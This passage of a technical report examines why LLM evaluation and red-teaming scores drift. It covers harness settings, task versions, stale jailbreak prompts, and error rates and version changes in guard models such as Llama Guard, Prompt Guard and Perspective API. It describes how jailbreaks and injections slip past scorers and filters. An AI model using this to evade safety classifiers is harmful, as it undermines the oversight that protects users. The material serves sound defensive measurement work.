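The limit on answer length has such a large effect because a model often works through a problem before giving the answer. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B reached the limit on 59.2% of the GSM8K problems and scored 51.55%. With 512 tokens, it reached the limit on only 3% and scored 92.04%, and limits above 1,024 brought no further gain. Models that write out long reasoning need even more tokens. In a separate run with reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B spent all 256 tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. A default limit that suited older models can therefore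 greatly understate a newer model's ability.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval because Azure's service rejected every request. SecEval allows five tokens, enough for a multiple-choice letter, but Azure requires a limit of at least 16. The benchmark's code then searched the error messages for answer letters and found a few by accident. RedSage-Bench's official settings end each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its opening reasoning, so the scorer received empty answers. Berriche and colleagues removed that rule, allowed longer responses and stripped out the reasoning before scoring, which raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

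Answer extraction can fail even when the response is complete. Verma applied three extraction rules to one saved set of responses. Taking the last number gave the highest score. Looking for a number after the marker "####" gave 87.87%, because some correct answers didn't follow the marker. The third rule looked for equations and phrases such as "answer is", and it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) cites this problem as a reason for evaluating the LFM2 language model with a private harness, since stricter open-source parsers may miss correct answers. That harness may well score the model fairly, but outsiders can't check it.

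Chat formatting matters most when a harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D at a particular position in the text, rather than letting the model write an answer. A chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, can move the answer away from that position. In Verma's test, probability scoring with a chat template gave Qwen3-14B 21.1% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, while three compatible methods gave 75.2% to 77.2%. The results of this method and of reading the generated answer differed by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a team can't convert old scores to a new method by adding a fixed correction.

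Sampling defaults determine how the model chooses each token. The paper for CyberMetric, another cybersecurity benchmark, specifies random sampling, but its released script in effect always takes the most likely token. For the model Primus-Merged, Berriche and colleagues found a 40-point gap between the two settings, and 274 of the 500 answers changed between right and wrong. They attribute most of the gap to whether the model followed the required answer format.

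These are extreme cases, and several of the largest affected only one of the ten models. Among the eight models for which Berriche and colleagues found a gap between extraction rules, the median gap was 1.3 points. The median gap between scoring generated answers and scoring probabilities was 2.8 points. So most settings will move most scores by a few points and occasionally make one collapse. A collapse is usually easy to spot, because anyone who reads twenty responses will notice that they are empty or cut short. A shift of three points can't be spotted this way, but it is enough to change whether a result passes a gate.

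### Differences between whole harnesses

When a team moves from one harness to another, many of these settings change together. The problem attracted attention in 2023, when Hugging Face found that different implementations of MMLU gave the same models different scores. Newer studies show that it persists. Berriche and colleagues reran their benchmarks on a harness that standardised prompts, limits, extraction and other settings. Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the computer security questions from MMLU, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that ranked high before tended to rank low afterwards.

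Other comparisons found closer agreement. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compared 18 results from its own harness with published scores for the same models. The median difference was about two points, but scores on two coding tests differed by about 13. On one of them, HumanEval, Dream-7B scored 44.5% instead of the published 57.9%. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared another new implementation with HELM, an established harness. Scores on six benchmarks typically differed by about seven points, and models often kept the same order. A careful reimplementation will probably produce broadly similar results, but its scores may not be close enough for an old threshold to remain valid.

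Running both harnesses side by side for a while shows directly whether their results differ. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a project to bring many benchmarks for AI agents into one harness. The project runs the same agent and model with the same settings in the original and new versions, which the paper calls a parity experiment. The project's developers warn that small differences in templates or scoring scripts can shift results by several points. They also regularly found reference solutions that failed the benchmark's own tests, so the original version isn't always correct.

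The software that runs the model can also affect attack results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran identical model weights on six inference engines, the programs that compute a model's responses. On the attack collection JailbreakBench, the success rate against DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B varied by 8.9 points, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently. Verma found that replacing only the component that computes attention within one engine changed the text of 39% to 55% of responses. A team that hosts its own model can therefore get a different score after updating only the engine.

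In research on agents, "harness" often means the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, which in a security test is part of the target. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, with a standard version of this software and 55.4% with Claude Code. *ClawProBench* (2026) also compared several versions of one such program, OpenClaw, which is closer to an ordinary upgrade. The largest changes between versions were about 0.05 in the overall score and 10 of the 68 test scenarios. Switching to a different program changed results more.

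Some differences are mistakes. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) examined reported problems in evaluation harnesses and found that 43.3% of the errors in their algorithms were in the scoring of individual answers. In lm-evaluation-harness, the code for BBQ, a test of social bias, always treated certain positions in a list as the "unknown" answers. The dataset had a different layout, so the program misclassified more than 8,000 items without reporting an error. Fixing the code would make new BBQ scores incomparable with old ones.

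### Task versions

A package's version number doesn't show which of its tests have changed, so some harnesses give each task its own version. The examples in lm-evaluation-harness's *Your First Task* start at 1.0. Anyone who makes a breaking change should raise the number and explain the change in the task's documentation. A team that upgrades the harness can then check whether the tasks it uses have new numbers.

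Two runs of the same task version can still be different tests. LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference* lists many settings that affect scores, including the prompt template, the text between examples, the number of examples and the rules for extracting answers. Users can override some of them on the command line, and this doesn't raise the task's version. One team may run a task with multiple-choice formatting while another asks the model to write its answer, and both can truthfully report version 1.0. The version number is therefore only useful together with the run's full configuration.

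Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for UK AISI's Inspect, uses a more informative scheme, in which each task version has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. According to Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, maintainers raise the number when scores may no longer be comparable, for example after a change to the data, the prompt or the scoring. They advance the letter when users have to call the task differently. Renaming an option turns 3-A into 3-B, and old results stay comparable. If an update makes both kinds of change, 3-A becomes 4-B.

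On 19 February 2026, version 3-A of MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, dropped a competition that had become unavailable. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes a team that tests GPT-4o on version 3-A, upgrades the package, and then tests GPT-5 on 4-B. If GPT-5 scores higher, some or all of the gain may come from the longer time limit. The team can either rerun GPT-4o on the new version or test GPT-5 on the old one. Rerunning costs more if there are many older models, but the old version lacks later corrections.

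Inspect records the task version in the log of each run, so a script can check it before comparing two results. *Position* (2026), which draws on experience building a harness for AI agents, warns that without explicit versions, analysis scripts silently compare scores from incompatible tests. In the same project, a mismatch between the program's Python and Go parts caused the harness to record every failed script as a success, and no task version would have revealed this bug. Task versions also depend on maintainers noticing that a change affects scores, so they can't replace a control set or a rerun of a known model.

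### Fixed attacks lose value

A maintained tool's attacks can become as outdated as an abandoned scanner's if nobody replaces them. When their success rate falls on a new model, the model may be more resistant to attacks in general, or it may only have learned to refuse those prompts and close copies of them. The success rate on the old prompts doesn't show which explanation is correct.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens. *The Moving Target* (2026) sets out a method for measuring part of it. The method tests successive releases of open chat models on fixed samples of 200 items from trustworthiness tests, averages over three prompt templates, and compares the changes with 5,000 simulations in which the models' true scores stay the same. This helps separate real changes from chance, which matters with samples this small. If an attack success rate falls from 10% to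 7% on 200 prompts, only six fewer attacks have succeeded, which could easily be chance.

To find the cause of a larger fall, a team can reword the old attacks without changing what they request. If the original prompts now succeed 2% of the time and the reworded ones still succeed 10% of the time, the model has mostly learned to refuse the published wording. The old list still shows whether a known weakness has returned, but its success rate is no longer a good estimate of how well the model would resist a new attacker.

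## Version drift in guard models and other scorers

An attack success rate depends on the scorer as well as on the prompts and the target. Every scorer misses some successful attacks and flags some failed ones. A new version of the scorer changes both kinds of error, so a team that rescores last month's saved responses can get a different rate.

### How scorer errors change the reported rate

Let *p* be the share of responses in which the attack really succeeded. The share of these that the scorer flags is its true positive rate (TPR). The share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake is its false positive rate (FPR). Real successes contribute p × TPR to the reported rate and failed attacks contribute (1 − p) × FPR, so

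observed rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to examine when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. If 100 of 1,000 responses are real successes, a scorer with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.02 flags 80 of the successes and 18 of the 900 failures. It reports 98 hits, or 9.8%, which is close to the true 10% only because the 20 misses and 18 false alarms nearly cancel out. If 1% of attacks succeed, the same scorer reports 2.8%, and about seven in ten of its hits are false alarms. If 40% succeed, it reports 33.2%.

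False alarms also build up when a tool counts a prompt as successful after a single hit. Suppose a target resists every attack and garak collects its default five responses to each prompt. With an FPR of 0.02, the scorer wrongly flags 2% of all responses (the pooled rate). If its mistakes are independent, it flags at least one response for 9.6% of prompts (hit@5, or 1 − 0.98⁵).

Solving the equation for *p* gives an estimate of the true rate:

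p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. For the scorer above, the correction gives (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.10. A team has to estimate the TPR and FPR by comparing the scorer's verdicts with human labels on a sample.

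The correction fails when the TPR equals the FPR, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a scorer flags successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about *p*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small gap between them is also a problem, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.3 points in the estimate when the gap is 0.78, and five points when it is 0.2. The estimate is negative if the observed rate is lower than the FPR.

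The human-labelled sample is often the weakest part. Suppose people label 200 failed attacks and the scorer flags four of them. The estimated FPR is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. With those two values, the formula gives true rates of 11.4% and 6.4%, before counting any uncertainty about the TPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and checked it on 164 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. To account for uncertainty, the study used resampling, recalculating its corrected results 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates and papers, which gave a range instead of a single number.

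More labels narrow the range, but the estimate still depends on the scorer making errors at the same rate everywhere. The GPT-5.4 study had to assume that the error rates from 164 pairs held for all 65,704. In security testing this assumption often fails, because one model's refusals can be harder to recognise than another's.

### How often scorers are wrong

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu measured scorer error in 2024. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models with about 5,000 prompts, and labelled more than 1,000 of the responses by hand. In the worst case, on prompts that exploit a model's social biases, garak's scorers had an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks. For these prompts, garak reported a 23% success rate on Cohere's Command R, with a margin of error of 26.4 points.

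The model-based scorers in PyRIT and Giskard made fewer errors, but some of the published margins look implausibly small for the sample size, such as 0.01% for a group of 310 prompts. The study also used garak 0.9 and an early development version of PyRIT, so its figures don't describe today's releases.

One text pattern used for scoring required "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful jailbreak because the model had left out the colon. Another counted the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had written that it was willing to produce unethical content. A judge model scored an answer that refused in one part and explained how to hide one's tracks online in the other. It identified the harmful part but marked the attack as failed because it treated any refusal as a failure.

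*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares more recent scorers, and the comparison is cleaner because all of them graded the same responses. It first reviews 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the scorer. Llama Guard was the most common classifier, used in ten papers.

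They then sent 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B using two attack methods, and collected 2,080 responses. One author labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack and found 48 successes. The table shows how eight scorers did on those 1,040 responses. The TPR, FPR and overall rates follow from the published counts.

| Scorer | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | TPR | FPR | Reported rate |
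|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | – | – | 4.6% |
| List of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1–5, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 79% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
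| GPT-4o, scale of 0–10, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% |

A correct total is poor evidence that a scorer is good, because false alarms and misses can cancel out. GPT-4o's rate on the 1–5 scale matched the human rate exactly, but a third of its hits were false alarms and it missed a third of the successes. OpenAI Moderation's rate was one percentage point too high, but only 13 of its 58 hits were real. Many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, because it scores the response without the request.

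The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. On the 1–5 scale, the researchers counted scores of 3 and above as successes. Counting only 5s, as some of the reviewed papers do, lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3% with no change in GPT-4o's scores. On the 0–10 scale, moving the cutoff changed the rate by less than a percentage point, because GPT-4o scored most responses near either end.

The HarmBench classifier shows why one correction may not suit two targets. It found 17 of the 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, mainly because it did not flag fake news and fake reviews. Its success rates were 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. Correcting both with the overall TPR and FPR from the table gives 6.9% and 2.4%, while the human labels give 4.2% and 5.0%. The correction needs separate error rates for each target, because using the overall rates makes the Llama 2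 estimate worse and leaves the two models in the wrong order.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that equal accuracy doesn't prevent this. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the scorer labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two kinds of judge often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made that mistake with other models.

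All these measurements depend on who decides what counts as a real success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak test. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Wan and colleagues relied on a single annotator, two older models and one set of requests, and their prompt for Llama Guard 3 omitted the model's official list of categories. Their error rates are therefore rough guides for other teams, but the disagreements among the scorers don't depend on the human labels. All eight scorers agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the other 112 included 39 of the 48 successes.

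### Llama Guard

Meta's Llama Guard models label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe and list the categories of harm they find. Each version is built from a different general-purpose model.

| Version | Released | Base model | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 |
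| Llama Guard 3 1B | September 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion parameters | 14 |

Llama Guard's category codes change between versions. In Llama Guard 2, S8 stands for weapons of mass destruction and S9 for hate. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the next version adds defamation at S5 and moves the later categories up by one, so S9 now stands for weapons and S10 for hate. A pipeline that counts S9 labels to track hate speech will keep running after the upgrade, but it will count weapons labels instead. The name "Llama Guard 3" also covers more than one scorer. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes a smaller model with a different base and one fewer category.

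Developers can also get a score from the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word. Meta used a threshold of 0.5 when it evaluated version 2. The version 3 card describes the same score but includes no recommended threshold, and the version 4 card reports results only for the final labels. A team that chose its own threshold for one version has to choose again for the next, because a probability of 0.7 from a different base model may not mean the same thing.

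Meta compared versions 2 and 3 on the same internal tests. The false positive rate fell from 8.1% to 4.0% for English responses, but rose from 0.1% to 2.3% for Spanish and from 1.2% to 3.6% for French. If almost no attacks succeed, the false positive rate largely determines the reported attack success rate, so this upgrade would lower the reported rate by about four percentage points for a team testing in English and raise it by about two for a team testing in Spanish.

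Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports a recall (TPR) of 69% and an FPR of 11% for version 4 on English text. Recall was four points higher than version 3's and the FPR three points lower, which puts version 3 at 65% and 14%. At a true success rate of 10% in both cases, the measured rate would be 19.1% with version 3 and 16.8% with version 4, so the target would seem to have improved by more than two points.

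These figures for version 3 are far worse than those on its own card, where Meta reports a recall of 93.1% and an FPR of 4.0% for English responses. The two cards use different tests, and the later one gives every category equal weight. A team that corrects its results using error rates from a model card can therefore get a wrong estimate. If version 3 performed as it did in the later test and flagged 19.1% of responses, correcting with the rates from its own card would give an estimate of 16.9%, when the true rate is 10%.

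Even a compressed copy of the same version can change a score. Meta's compressed copy of Llama Guard 3 is about 40% smaller than the original. Its error rates barely change for ordinary English responses, but for responses involving tools such as web search, the false positive rate falls from 17.6% to 15.5% and recall from 88.4% to 86.5%. If 10% of these responses were actually unsafe, the share flagged as unsafe would fall from 24.7% to 22.6%.

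### Prompt Guard and Protect AI's classifier

Prompt Guard and Protect AI's injection classifier classify prompts, not responses. A team can use them to measure how many attacks a filter would stop, but not whether an attack succeeded against the target model. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* warns that the model isn't designed to judge responses.

The first Prompt Guard, from July 2024, has three labels, including "jailbreak" and "injection". According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, "jailbreak" covers open attempts to override a model's instructions, and "injection" covers any out-of-place instruction in outside text. The injection label also applies to polite requests, such as Meta's example of a web page that asks the model to recommend a certain product over all others.

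In version 2, from April 2025, Meta removed the injection label because it found the label's aim too broad to be useful. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two labels, "benign" and "malicious", and applies "malicious" only to explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The request to recommend a product is benign by that definition, so version 2 may pass text that version 1 flagged correctly under its own rules. Any difference between the two versions' detection rates on a set of injections therefore partly reflects the change in definition.

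Changing the labels can also break code, sometimes without an error. Version 1's sample code reads the jailbreak probability from the third position in the output. Version 2's output has only two positions, so the same line raises an error. But a program that checks whether the label is "JAILBREAK" will never find a match in version 2, which returns "MALICIOUS" instead, so it will finish normally and report that the filter caught nothing.

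The scores changed as well, although both versions use the same base model. Meta altered the training objective to stop harmless text from getting very high scores, and changed the tokenizer so that attackers can't hide a phrase by inserting spaces. In Meta's tests, with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, version 1 caught 21.2% of jailbreaks and version 2 caught 97.5%. Version 1 still ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 98.7% of the time, but it gave a few harmless prompts extremely high scores. A threshold high enough to let those through also let most attacks through. A threshold tuned for version 1 therefore can't be assumed to suit version 2.

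Protect AI's prompt injection classifier kept the same labels in its second version, but what they cover changed. Version 1 dates from November 2023 and version 2 from April 2024. Both use Microsoft's DeBERTa as a base and return 0 for no injection and 1 for an injection. The training data for version 1 included a collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks (Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*). For version 2, the company removed most jailbreaks because it considered them a separate problem that needed its own classifier (Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard*). Code written for version 1 runs unchanged with version 2, but a team that relied on version 1 to catch jailbreaks may lose some of that protection when it upgrades.

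The published accuracy figures don't show how the handling of jailbreaks changed, because they come from a test of injections. Protect AI tested both versions on the same prompts, and the results were nearly the same. Recall rose from 99.6% to 99.7%, and precision rose from 90.9% to 91.6%. Together with the accuracy figures, these imply that version 1 flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts and version 2 about 9%.

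The version number doesn't identify the exact files either, so a team also has to pin the revision. In March 2024, Protect AI added and deleted files in *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* without changing the model's name. One of the added files was an optimised copy of the model, which may not give exactly the same verdicts. The program that runs the model can also switch to a different one. At one point Protect AI switched LLM Guard's API to lighter classifiers that were faster and slightly less accurate, so a team that moved from the Python library to the API could have changed its scorer unintentionally.

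### Do two versions agree on the same text?

The model cards for these three families don't report how many individual texts two versions label differently, and there seems to be no public measurement of this for guard models. The overall rates give only wide bounds on the disagreement. On Meta's English test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14% of the harmless responses and Llama Guard 4 flagged 11%. The two versions could disagree on as few as 3% of these responses, if version 3 also flagged everything version 4 did, or as many as 25%, if they flagged entirely different responses. A team can measure the disagreement on its own data by running both versions on saved responses and counting the changed verdicts in each direction.

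Direct comparisons of judge model versions have found some very large differences. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had different versions of the same model lines review a set of scientific papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from acceptance to rejection and none went the other way. Under other prompts, the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 74 points, while no change of prompt moved any one model by more than 25. The comparison covered only about two dozen papers, and a safety judge would probably change less because recognising a refusal is far less subjective than grading a paper. Still, the result shows that grades can change between model versions even when the grading prompt stays the same.

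Some disagreement between an old judge and a new one is only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who also asked the same version the same questions again. Its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If a new judge disagrees with the old one on 5% of responses, the team should first rerun the old judge on the same responses and check how often its verdicts change. A guard model on the team's own machine, with fixed weights and settings, should have much less of this noise.

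A judge's behaviour may also change while its version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to grade an agent that adapts to feedback, and measured how strongly the grades steered the agent. In May 2026 the effect was large in all eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and model name, it was exactly zero in all eight. The study concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That is possible, but this is a single case, and a fault in the surrounding software could also produce an exact zero every time, for example if the program could no longer read the grades. The stored grades would be better evidence than the final score.

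### An upgrade in numbers

Suppose a team replaces the scorer from the first example with a new version that has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.08. The team rescores the same 1,000 responses, of which 100 are real successes.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes flagged (of 100) | 80 | 95 |
| Failed attacks flagged (of 900) | 18 | 72 |
| Reported rate | 9.8% | 16.7% |
| Share of hits that are real | 82% | 57% |
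| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |

The target hasn't changed, but the reported rate has risen by 6.9 points. A gate set at 15% would now block the release. Of the 69 additional hits, 15 are real successes that the old version missed and 54 are false alarms.

The new version misses only 5 successes instead of 20, which matters if people review every hit and a missed attack has serious consequences. The gap between its TPR and FPR is also wider, 0.87 instead of 0.78, so the correction is a little more stable. However, its uncorrected estimate of the attack success rate is much less accurate at this value of *p*.

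The correction gives 10% for both versions, but only if the team updates the error rates together with the scorer. Using the old TPR and FPR with the new result gives (0.167 − 0.02) / 0.78, or 18.8%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 16.7%.

Subtracting 6.9 points from every future result won't work either. For these two versions, the difference in the reported rate is

0.15p + 0.06(1 − p) = 0.06 + 0.09p,

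so it grows from 6 points when no attacks succeed to 15 when all of them do. The same problem arises if the team raises the new scorer's threshold until it reports 9.8% again. The two versions would agree on this set of responses but could diverge as soon as the target improved or a different attack became common. Rescoring the saved responses from earlier releases is more reliable, because it puts the whole history on the new scale. A control set then shows whether the new verdicts are closer to human judgement.

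### Frozen and updated guards

If a team never upgrades its guard model, the scores stay comparable, as with LLM Guard's archived classifiers. But the model's true positive rate falls if new attacks produce harmful text that it doesn't recognise, such as answers in code or in another language.

In the earlier example, the old scorer reported a rate of 9.8% when 100 of 1,000 responses were successful attacks. Over the next year, the developers fix half of these weaknesses, so the familiar attacks succeed 50 times. A new kind of attack succeeds 100 times, but the scorer detects only 20% of these successes. It flags 40 of the familiar successes, 20 of the new ones and 17 of the 850 failures, which gives a reported rate of 7.7%. The team sees an improvement, although the true rate has risen from 10% to 15%.

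There is good evidence that guard models detect a smaller share of unfamiliar attacks. The first Prompt Guard caught 99.9% of jailbreaks from the same sources as its training data and 97.5% from a separate English collection, but only 71.4% of a set of difficult indirect injections. Meta also tested several detectors in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for AI agents, with thresholds that reduced the agents' usefulness by about 3%. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, its predecessor 67.6% and Protect AI's classifier 22.2%. Meta ran this test on its own product, so the ranking deserves some caution. These results compare different attacks at one time rather than tracking an unchanged guard over several years, so they don't show how quickly a guard goes out of date.

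A guard model can also fall behind because the definition of harm changes. On the test that Meta built for Llama Guard 2, the first Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.665, compared with 0.915 for the new version. Meta attributes the lower score to the expansion from 6 to 11 harm categories, five of which the older model was not trained on. The older model had a lower false positive rate (2.7% versus 4.0%), so a team tracking only false positives would have had no reason to replace it.

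Not every team can choose when its scorer changes. In 2024 Protect AI wrote that its classifiers were cheap enough to retrain as often as every week, but LLM Guard is now archived, so the public ones will stay as they are unless somebody else trains them. The owner of a hosted classifier, by contrast, can retrain it at any time, as happened with Google's Perspective API. Google Cloud's Model Armor, a hosted filter for prompts and responses, offers aliases called "Latest" and "Stable". According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026), on 18 September "Latest" moved to version 4 of the filter and "Stable" to version 3. "Stable" points to an older version but also moves, so a team that follows either alias will see its scorer change.

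It is usually best to score every response with both a frozen guard and a current one. The frozen guard's scores show the trend, and the current guard is more likely to detect new attacks. Running a second classifier on saved text takes little compute compared with generating the responses. People should first read the responses that only the current guard flags, which will be a mix of false alarms and attacks that the frozen guard misses. If the number of these responses grows while both versions stay fixed, the attacks or the target's responses have changed, and it is time to choose a new baseline.

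## Hosted services that change or close

A team can freeze a guard model only if it has the model's files. Many scorers run on a provider's servers, which receive the team's text and return a score. The team can check the hash of each file in a downloaded package, but it can't do this with a hosted service. It chooses the text and the model name to send, but the provider decides which model that name refers to, how the model is configured and how long it stays available.

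Pinning the software that sends requests to a hosted model doesn't keep the model from changing or being withdrawn. In January 2024, Rebuff (2024) pinned the version of OpenAI's Python library that its injection detector used. This protected it from changes in the library, but OpenAI still hosted the model that graded the prompts. Providers can offer a fixed version of a model under a dated name, but users can't verify that it stays the same, and providers eventually retire it.

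Some software also switches models automatically. Superagent, a toolkit that checks messages with a hosted model, lets users name a backup, which it calls when the first model returns error 429, 500, 502 or 503, meaning that the service is overloaded or has failed. The backup keeps a filter running, but in a test, it means that a different model will grade some responses on a busy day. Unless the log records which model graded each response, the team can't separate them afterwards. Superagent doesn't call the backup on error 404, the usual code for something that no longer exists, so the backup may not help when a provider retires the first model.

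### How Perspective API changed

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has rated text for toxicity since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The service returns six scores between 0 and 1, for general toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on a person's identity.

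For years the Perspective API was the standard toxicity scorer. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to remove toxic text from training data, and 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions. Another 83 compared it with other classifiers, and 18 critiqued it.

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But it published no version numbers or changelog. It announced some updates in an online group and warned that it couldn't announce them all. Users couldn't call an earlier version.

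Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how changes to the Perspective service affected scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and its continuation. Researchers give a model the prompts and measure how toxic its continuations are. The collection's published Perspective scores date from 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023, the number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

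Many of the new scores look like corrections. The score for a plain description of an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and a question about developing an internet-connected product went from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose for sentences with unusual compound swear words, in one case from 0.11 to 0.89. The retrained model probably scored text better, but its results weren't comparable with the old ones.

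The HELM harness had this problem with its public ranking of models. HELM scored each model's responses when the model joined the ranking and kept the result, so models that joined at different times could have been scored by different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored responses of all 37 models. The toxic fraction, the share of responses that Perspective rates as toxic, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, including at least 11 whose own scores had stayed the same.

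OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest, from 35th place to 23rd, when its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The change in rank exaggerates the change in score, because many models had nearly equal scores. The least toxic models hardly moved. A team that used HELM to choose among the best models would probably have made the same choice, but a team that compared models in the middle of the table might not have.

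Research papers had the same problem when they copied older results. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, compared new scores for UDDIA with an earlier paper's published scores for other methods. A few months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved responses from all the methods. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity, the average score of the most toxic of 25 responses to each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Even so, UDDIA did less well against the other methods than in its own paper, because the earlier comparison had mixed two versions of the scorer.

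Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins a benchmark. If the scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model. The texts serve as a control set without human labels, so rescoring them can show that a service has changed but not whether its new scores are more accurate.

### What Perspective's closure ends

This remedy will soon stop working for Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users migrate. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and for higher usage limits after February 2026. Existing users have until the closing date to score anything they may want to compare later, within their current limits. At one request a second, 100,000 saved responses take about 28 hours.

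Hartmann and colleagues have preserved some of Perspective's scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they sent it the contents of 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They obtained scores for 5,897,618 of the 6,162,826 records, and most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The public archive contains the scores, an identifier for each record and the time of each request, but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets.

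Teams can use the archive as a fixed reference for choosing a replacement by running a new classifier on the same texts and comparing its scores with Perspective's. The archive can't provide scores for a new model's responses, however. The service also never reported which version of its model produced a score, so if Jigsaw retrained the model during those three months, the archive contains scores from both versions. The request times would help to separate them only if somebody knew when the model changed.

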